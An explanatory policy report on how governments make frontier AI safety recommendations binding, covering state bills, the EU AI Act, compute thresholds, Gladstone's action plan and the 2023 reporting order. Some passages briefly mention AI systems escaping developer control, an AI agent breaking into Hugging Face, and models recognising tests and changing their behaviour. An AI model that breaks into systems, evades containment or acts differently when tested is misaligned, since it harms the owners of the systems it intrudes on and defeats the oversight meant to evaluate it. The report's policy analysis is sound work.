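# How governments turn non-binding safety recommendations for advanced AI into binding obligations

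## What action plans recommend and what makes a recommendation binding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. Its developer, the company that trains it, learns much of what it can do only by testing it after training. Some of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that they help attackers as well as defenders. Heim and Koessler give automated hacking as an example in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and add that a failure could do more harm as more people rely on a model.

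Two events in 2026 gave governments concrete cases of the risks from advanced AI. In April the US developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented security incident.

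Texts on AI safety vary greatly in legal force. An action plan lists what a government means to do, or what its advisers think it should do. Most of its recommendations are addressed to ministries and agencies, and a developer that ignores them breaks no law. A company pledge is a public promise by developers. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a signatory that breaks them risks little beyond its reputation. A code turns such promises into detailed measures. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A statute applies to every company that meets its definitions, whether or not the company agreed to it, and a court or agency can enforce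 it.

Lawyers call unenforceable texts soft law and enforceable ones hard law. The advantage of soft law, according to Liu (2026) in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, is that governments can write and revise it quickly, while a bill on AI may be out of date before it leaves committee.

### The recurring measures

The texts differ less in what they ask for. CSIS compared nine of them. Six are US state bills: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed; New York's RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315; Michigan HB 4668; and Massachusetts S. 2630. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four duties appear in all nine: the developer must write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the risks of its models, and take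 steps to reduce those risks. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped to shape the texts, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the nine texts had been written independently.

A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists the capabilities the developer tests for, the level of risk the developer will not accept, and what the developer does when a model reaches that level. Most of the bills also require a review at least once a year. SB 53 holds developers accountable for following their own frameworks, so the strength of the duty depends partly on what each developer chose to write.

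*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model for such capabilities before release. The main ones listed in the US bills are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most of the bills also include loss of control over the model itself. The developer, a government body or an outside laboratory can run the tests. Many companies already publish results in "model cards", though not consistently, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed while SB 53 was still a bill. The bill also called for companies to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, which no major developer did at the time.

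*Protection of model weights* requires developers to use physical security and cybersecurity to keep intruders and unauthorised staff away from the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's controls on its use. Eight of the nine texts include security measures. CSIS finds their absence from Anthropic's proposal surprising.

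In an *incident report*, a developer tells an authority, within a set time, that something serious has gone wrong. California, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill generally allow 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour exception. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to people, property or the environment. Michigan's bill lets the developer decide whether to report.

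The sharpest disagreement is over third-party audits, in which an outside body checks the developer's work. Illinois and the Michigan bill require outside review, while California, New York and the Massachusetts bill only require developers to disclose whether they used any. Legislators added mandatory audits to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before passage. The EU code calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or the developer can find nobody qualified. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues correctly that without audits California depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. However, few independent evaluators exist, their methods vary, and CSIS fears that legal duties and penalties like those in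 Illinois could drive some of them away.

*Whistleblower protection* bars developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities, and SB 53 also requires developers to tell staff about this right. The protection costs little, and seven of the nine texts include it, all except the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act. The first version of the RAISE Act did include it.

*Licensing* would go much further, because developers would need permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but the idea now appears mainly in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates several of these proposals, which differ widely on where controls should start. One would license or monitor training runs from 10²² operations and ban them above 10²⁴, while two others would begin at 10²⁵ and ban only above 10²⁷. In the US, Executive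 Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of unreleased models and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, as Liu notes.

The last element is the *power to halt a release* or shut down a model already in use. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer state bills does. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but that duty was also dropped. CSIS illustrates the consequence with Mythos, which Anthropic chose to hold back but another company might have sold. Soares reports that members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" again after the Hugging Face break-in.

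### From recommendation to obligation

Any of these measures can appear in a pledge or a statute. To be binding, a measure needs six things: a legal authority that empowers someone to impose it, a duty-holder who must comply, a trigger for the duty, a required act, a supervisor who checks compliance, and a sanction for failure. The table compares the Seoul commitments with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Its last two rows draw on *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

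| Part | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None | An EU regulation |
| Duty-holder | Companies that signed | Any provider of such a model on the EU market |
| Trigger | The company's signature | Training compute above a set amount, or designation by the AI Office |
| Required act | Publish a safety framework; withhold models that pose unacceptable risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
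| Supervisor | None | European Commission |
| Sanction | Loss of reputation | Fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million; restricted access to the market |

A text can have some of these parts and lack others. The EU regime's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, so the duties had no working sanction for the first year.

Governments have six main instruments for supplying the parts that a recommendation lacks. A *statute* can supply all of them at once, but a legislature has to pass it. An *order under an existing statute* lets the executive use powers the legislature has already granted, though a successor can easily cancel the order. An *export licence* controls which recipients abroad, and which foreign nationals, may receive a technology. A *procurement contract* sets terms that companies must accept to sell to the government.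 A *technical standard* has force only when a law, contract or audit refers to it. *Consumer-protection law* lets an agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission pursue a company that deceives the public, possibly including one that breaks its published safety promises.

Liu shows how several instruments can work together. In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary cybersecurity framework, and in 2016 the yearly audits of federal agencies adopted its five headings. A 2017 executive order then gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and the White House budget office could cut the computing budgets of those that fell short. Government contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies with aligned security programmes a defence against data-breach lawsuits. By contrast, the Obama administration's voluntary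 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 stalled when a 2015 draft to make it enforceable found no sponsor in Congress. Liu attributes the difference to the executive having control over its own agencies and contractors but not over Facebook or Google.

She infers that federal purchasing could make AI rules binding in the same way. This seems plausible for products that the government buys, but two cases are weak evidence, and the NIST framework remains voluntary for private critical infrastructure. A purchase contract also doesn't ordinarily cover a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use.

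### The compute threshold

A law triggered by "dangerous" models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. Most frontier AI laws use a threshold of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The unit counts operations, although CSIS describes it as operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's illustration, one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

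For large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of training tokens (word fragments). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains the 6. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

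Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk, and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US reporting order. The same model would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but fall below the American threshold. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, for which Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

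A supervisor can check the figure against the hardware used by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that speed achieved (utilisation). With 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and 40% utilisation, the model in the example would take about 66 days to train. If a developer declared the same chips and utilisation but six months of training, the two estimates would not match.

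For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

Regulators must also decide which computation to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but exclude safety testing and failed experiments. They accept estimates accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% more computation, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. That argument is weaker now. Erben and colleagues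 cite an estimate of about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, not a measure of danger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms the burden. They argue that evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Verification is hard in practice because few developers publish their compute figures. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates these figures, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a list from about mid-2025. CSIS, citing Epoch's tracking as of May 2026, places the same model above 10²⁶ FLOP. For a model near a compute threshold, a regulator depends heavily on the developer's own count.

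### Why a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold written into law goes out of date in two directions. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also use more compute over time, so the threshold comes to cover models that are no longer exceptional. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after about a year and a half. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

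Erben and colleagues would raise the EU compute threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year, mainly because a regulator can examine only so many models properly. Their reasoning holds if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, but a threshold meant to control a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, should fall as that capability takes less compute to produce. They also describe how developers could keep improving old models with additional training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute barely increased, and no adjustment to the threshold would fix this.

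Some laws therefore add a second way to cover models. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the compute threshold. Under a draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, and the legislature would have had to pass a new law to include them, but the final text dropped this slower process. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Michigan's bill would use spending thresholds instead to include cheaper models. It would cover any model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous twelve months. CSIS interprets those figures as an attempt to cover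 DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost $6 million.

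## The 2024 action plan commissioned by the US State Department

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department invited bids for a study of the risks from advanced AI. Its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation already monitored chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and wanted advice on whether to monitor AI too, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The $250,000 contract went to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who ran it with the former Defense Department official Mark Beall, had briefed officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that handling them was another team or department's job.

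The company delivered its plan on 26 February 2024, and it became public two weeks later. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) addresses the dangers of weaponisation, such as the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which a system escapes its developer's efforts to contain it. It argues that competition makes both worse by pushing developers to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. The first page states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the department or the US government, so the plan was not binding on the department, which had paid for it, or on anyone else.

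The action plan draws on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. The team also held workshops at which weapons experts from across the US government challenged its analysis and recommendations, as Jeremie Harris explains in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*. Such interviews can bring out worries that employees would not voice in public, but a handful of anonymous accounts can't show how common those worries are. Some company staff put the chance that AI would have "global and irreversible" effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, though that phrase is loose enough to include a swung election. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology finds "a lot of hype"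 in the report but also many real threats. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that the team had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across all important fields).

### The five lines of effort

The plan groups its measures into five "lines of effort", a term from military planning for a set of related tasks. Each depends on a different part of government and a different instrument.

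The first line is a set of interim safeguards that the executive would put in place during the first one to three years. An "AI Observatory" would monitor the most advanced systems, and an interagency task force would oversee temporary safety and security rules for developers. The executive would also tighten controls on the AI supply chain, which VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes as cloud services, models and hardware. One option was to grant export licences only for chips with built-in technology that shows whether they are being used in a large training run. The executive would act through export controls and orders under existing statutes. The full plan names four laws that might provide the authority but warns that they may not apply. One is the Defense Production Act, which the White House had used in October 2023 to require reports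 from developers. If no law sufficed, the fallback was to ask developers to follow the rules voluntarily.

Under the second line, preparedness, federal agencies would form working groups, train their staff, agree on a list of warning signs for AI incidents, and write contingency plans. They could do most of this by internal directive, and it would bind only the government itself. The regulator would also use the contingency plans to determine how much warning the government needs before a hostile group or state acquires a dangerous model, and would set its thresholds accordingly. Gladstone had a commercial interest in the preparedness line because it sells AI training to the government.

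The plan's third line of effort covers research and standards. The government would fund work on AI safety, including "alignment" research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This funding would depend on Congress. Agencies would also write safety and security standards and revise them regularly, and the interim rules or a later statute could adopt those standards. According to the full plan, a test can reveal a dangerous capability but can't prove that a model lacks one, and a more capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

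The fourth line of effort would require Congress to pass a statute creating a Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and to license the development and deployment of advanced models. The plan projects that this stage would begin after four years or more. The same legislation would establish civil and criminal liability. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent accidental harm, to keep their systems from infiltrating other people's systems, and to protect their model weights. A developer that ignored an order to stop could face felony charges. In an emergency, the government could suspend licences, require a developer to disable particular capabilities, or halt development across the industry. Companies could later sue for their losses if the government failed to justify the order.

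The fifth line would extend the system abroad through diplomacy and treaties. An International AI Agency would verify that countries keep to the agreed safeguards, and a separate arrangement among allies would control the supply chain. This is meant to prevent an arms race, but the plan explains little about why China would accept limits designed by the United States and its allies.

### Why the executive would act first

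Harris and colleagues make licensing the centre of the plan but place it fourth, for two main reasons. AI develops so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking before its results took effect, and the supply chain becomes harder to control as it spreads. A government that tightens chip exports can't recover the chips it has already let out. Early executive action would give the government time to train officials and draft standards, so that Congress would not have to create a regulator from scratch.

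The sequence makes administrative sense but is legally weak. Under the full plan, the interim rules would resemble the permanent licensing system as closely as possible. However, the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes rules of vast economic and political significance, and no statute clearly allowed any agency to license AI models. In June 2024, four months after Gladstone delivered the plan, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Export controls are legally more secure because Congress has expressly authorised them. A temporary licensing system would probably have faced litigation for its first few years, and a new president could have cancelled it.

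The second stage may also never come. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that President Trump's executive steps amounted to a licensing regime. It said the White House decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, under a framework it refuses to publish. Gladstone's sequence would have replaced executive discretion with a statute, an agency and published rules. If a government stops after the first stage, developers are subject to that discretion without those protections.

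### Compute tiers and published weights

The full plan illustrates licensing with four tiers of training compute. Below 10²³ FLOP, developers could work largely as before. From 10²³ to 10²⁴, they would have lighter duties and would also have to run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A score of 70% would move the model up a tier. From 10²⁴, developers would need a licence and would have to guard the weights closely, because the plan treats a leak at this level as irreversible and a possible threat to national security. From 10²⁵, nobody could train a model, on the grounds that developers could not yet be confident of controlling it.

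These numbers attracted much of the criticism, with reason. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year before the plan appeared, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the example ceiling. TIME describes the ceiling as just above GPT-4, and the two accounts may differ because OpenAI has never published the true figure. All 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have been illegal to train unless the agency had raised the ceiling in the meantime.

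Edouard Harris replied that every threshold in the report was an example, not a recommendation. The numbers were meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of licensing thresholds, and he expected any concrete figure to go out of date quickly. The agency could raise the ceiling as developers produced better evidence of safety, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities. His reply answers objections to the specific figures but not to the structure, which sets a ceiling somewhere near the frontier and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exceed it.

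In a June 2024 guide for Congress, Gladstone AI (2024) stated explicitly that developers would have to demonstrate "with high confidence" that a model is safe and secure before they begin developing it. This standard is very demanding because nobody can test a model before it is developed.

The plan also urges the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty, because a developer can't withdraw weights once others have copied them. "You just take the damage," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat. Anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards or train the model further for an attack, so a model that seems safe at release may not stay safe.

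### The breakout timeline

The action plan bases its thresholds on the *AI breakout timeline*, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that equals the current state of the art. The measure resembles "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The regulator uses the warning time that contingency planners need to calculate how much computing power it can allow outside its supervision. In the plan's example, the target is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

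The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Gladstone. Suppose that the model needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% utilisation.

Work required: (2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

Time available: 18 months ≈ 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds

Chips needed: (5 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (4.73 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,060

An actor with about 1,060 such chips would therefore need the full 18 months, while one with 10,000 would need about 58 days. To guarantee 18 months of warning, a regulator would have to know about every cluster of more than roughly a thousand chips. A thousand is only about 0.3% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024. The example shows why the plan combines licences for models with controls on hardware, because a limit on training runs would have little effect if an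 unlicensed group could quietly assemble the chips.

The warning time also shrinks quickly as training gets cheaper. CNAS, a Washington think tank that specialises in defence, estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years on current trends, or roughly fourfold a year and eightfold in 18 months. A breakout that takes 18 months on a given hardware budget today would take a little over two months on the same budget if it began 18 months later. The regulator would have to keep lowering its limits, which would bring ever smaller companies and research groups under supervision.

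According to TIME, the report says that better algorithms could eventually make it impractical to contain advanced AI by limiting computing power. The new agency might therefore explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though the report says this could harm the US industry and prove unfeasible. A ceiling on computing power would itself speed up such research, because developers barred from training larger models would have more reason to make efficient use of the computing power they are allowed.

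### Objections and replies

Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. He expected it to keep attaching reporting and other duties to thresholds unless there was an outside shock. The Mythos model and the Hugging Face break-in in 2026 were roughly that kind of shock, but his prediction has still held.

Many critics worry about innovation. Gladstone replies that the licensing rules would cover only the most advanced systems, and that better protection against theft would help American companies keep their lead. The plan also warns against heavy burdens on small firms. Jeremie Harris adds that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everybody. The point about theft is persuasive for security rules, which burden developers but leave them free to build. It doesn't justify a ceiling, which would hold back American developers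 while foreign ones continued, with only chip controls to restrain them until the treaty at the end of the plan took effect.

A related complaint is that licensing protects large companies, since only they can afford to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* reports the same complaint about Anthropic's more recent ideas. It is a weaker criticism of Gladstone's motives, because Gladstone relies mainly on government revenue and takes no venture capital or donations, but the effect on competition could be the same whoever proposed the rule.

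The case against compute thresholds has grown stronger since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A licensing system based on training compute would miss both. The plan's MMLU test was meant to catch unusually efficient models, but only developers already above 10²³ FLOP would have had to run it.

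Allen doubted that a US ban on publishing model weights would achieve much, and asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe. A ban would also invite a First Amendment challenge, because courts may treat publishing software as speech and are very reluctant to let the government stop speech in advance. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. He argued, correctly, that publication is irreversible, but a ban in one country can't prevent publication in another.

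Others have since proposed less drastic measures. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours a tiered approach to releasing weights over a simple choice between open and closed. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended audits of certain closed models because their abilities indicate what open models will soon be able to do. Mishcon de Reya argues that restrictions deter weaker attackers but do little against anyone who can train a model or steal one. It also argues that the case for restrictions becomes much stronger once models consistently surpass human experts at hacking. If the reports about Mythos are right, models are much closer to that point than they were when Gladstone wrote the action plan.

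### Which proposals found a legal form

The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone turned to Congress with a June 2024 guide that recommended licences for developers, hardware suppliers and data-centre providers, and added protection for whistleblowers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) later discussed the security, ownership and funding of a possible national AI project.

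Parts of the plan have since appeared in law or policy, though it is hard to credit Gladstone with them because others were proposing similar measures at the time. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set worldwide rules on access to computing power, close to the supply-chain controls the plan proposed, but President Trump rescinded it (CNAS, 2025). His own AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritises evaluations and research into how models work, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic has proposed a milder form of licensing, with federal testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

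| Gladstone's proposal | Legal form by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interim duties for developers | Reporting under a 2023 order that predated the plan and that President Trump revoked in 2025 |
| Supply-chain controls | Export controls on chips, and in June 2026 an export-control order against Anthropic |
| Safety research and standards | Priorities in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which binds no developer |
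| Compute tiers | Thresholds that trigger duties in the EU and California, but no ceiling on training |
| Federal licensing agency | None, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing |
| Civil and criminal liability | Civil penalties under state laws, but no federal regime |
| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | None in the United States |
| International AI Agency | None |

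## The 2023 White House commitments and the reporting order that followed

When Gladstone delivered its plan in February 2024, American developers already had one binding federal duty, which was to report on their largest models. The duty came from an order that President Biden had based on some of the promises seven companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

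### The eight commitments

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" major new models, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with each other and governments.

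On security, the companies committed to guard unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, or extend existing reward schemes to AI. The four commitments on trust were to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, to publish reports on what new models can and can't do, to research social risks, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

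The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. That wording doesn't specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they meet this test. A signatory could argue today that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has released it from its promises, and nobody is responsible for ruling on that claim.

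The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, a limit that CNAS noted within days. This exempted every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and any later model slightly less powerful than the leading ones. The September text instead covered any new model more powerful than its own company's previous best, which brought in companies whose models trailed the frontier.

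The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use consumer-protection law to enforce the commitments, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that vague wording would not protect the companies, because the FTC considers the overall message an ordinary consumer receives. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over opaque privacy policies on this basis, though most of its privacy cases end in settlements. The argument is stronger for a specific promise, such as running an insider-threat programme, than for the promise to "commit generally" to protecting children, which almost any effort would satisfy.

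Companies could also keep some of the promises with little or no change to what they already did. They would have red-teamed their models before release anyway, according to Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*.

### How the order made reporting compulsory

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. An opinion article in The Hill explains that presidents have mostly used the Act to put government orders at the front of a manufacturer's queue, or to offer loans and purchase commitments that increase supply. The order used a less familiar power in Title VII, which lets the president demand reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies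 of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order gave the department 90 days to require three kinds of information from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or intended to:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected the training process from attack;
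- who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its abilities, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. It also set compute thresholds that applied until the department wrote its own. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A cluster was reportable if it was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

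On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report. A company that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The bureau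 would cover biological models in a separate survey.

The rule would have affected very few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models, and the bureau acknowledged that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

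The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in one data centre, and specified that computing speed should be counted "without sparsity". Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles a chip's rated speed. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites 1,979 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100, which is the doubled rating. At that rating, about 50,500 chips reach 10²⁰ operations per second, but without sparsity it takes about 101,000. The original order did not say which rating to use, so an owner of 70,000 chips could not have been sure whether it had to report.

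A cluster of 16,000 H100s would fall far below the threshold for reporting clusters, but at 40% utilisation it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months, and its owner would have to report the training run. The cluster threshold would let the government learn about larger clusters before anyone had decided what to train on them.

Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules making American cloud companies report when a foreigner used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The president based this requirement on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

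### Reporting and safety

The reporting duty had all six parts of a binding obligation, but it required only disclosure. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer had to tell the Commerce Department and describe any safeguards it had added. It could release the model the next day without breaking section 4.2. A developer with poor security for its model weights had to describe that security, but the order set no minimum standard.

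The order did not clearly require developers to run safety tests. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. PPC Land (2026) overstates section 4.2 when it describes the order as requiring developers to conduct safety tests.

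A duty to report can still influence a developer, because a company that must describe its security to the government in writing, under threat of penalties, has a reason to fix weaknesses it would be embarrassed to report. Under the proposed rule, officials would also have learned of a large training run up to six months before it began, but they would have needed another law to stop it.

Much of what the companies promised in 2023 also stayed voluntary. Section 4.2 did not require them to reward outsiders for finding flaws or to research social risks. The reports it did require were confidential, so they could not replace the public reports promised in the sixth commitment.

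### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans soon attacked this use of the Act. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She said President Biden had used emergency powers to obtain information about AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

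The main legal objection was that the Act exists to increase production. The attorneys general of 20 states argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that it lets the government promote and prioritise production but not act as gatekeeper for a new technology. At a March 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise said the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that curtailed innovation.

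This objection would be strong against an order that used the Act to block a model, but it is weaker against a demand for information, because Title VII expressly authorises reports for studies of industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security already ran mandatory surveys of other sectors under the same provision. A study of whether industry can supply the military doesn't itself have to increase production.

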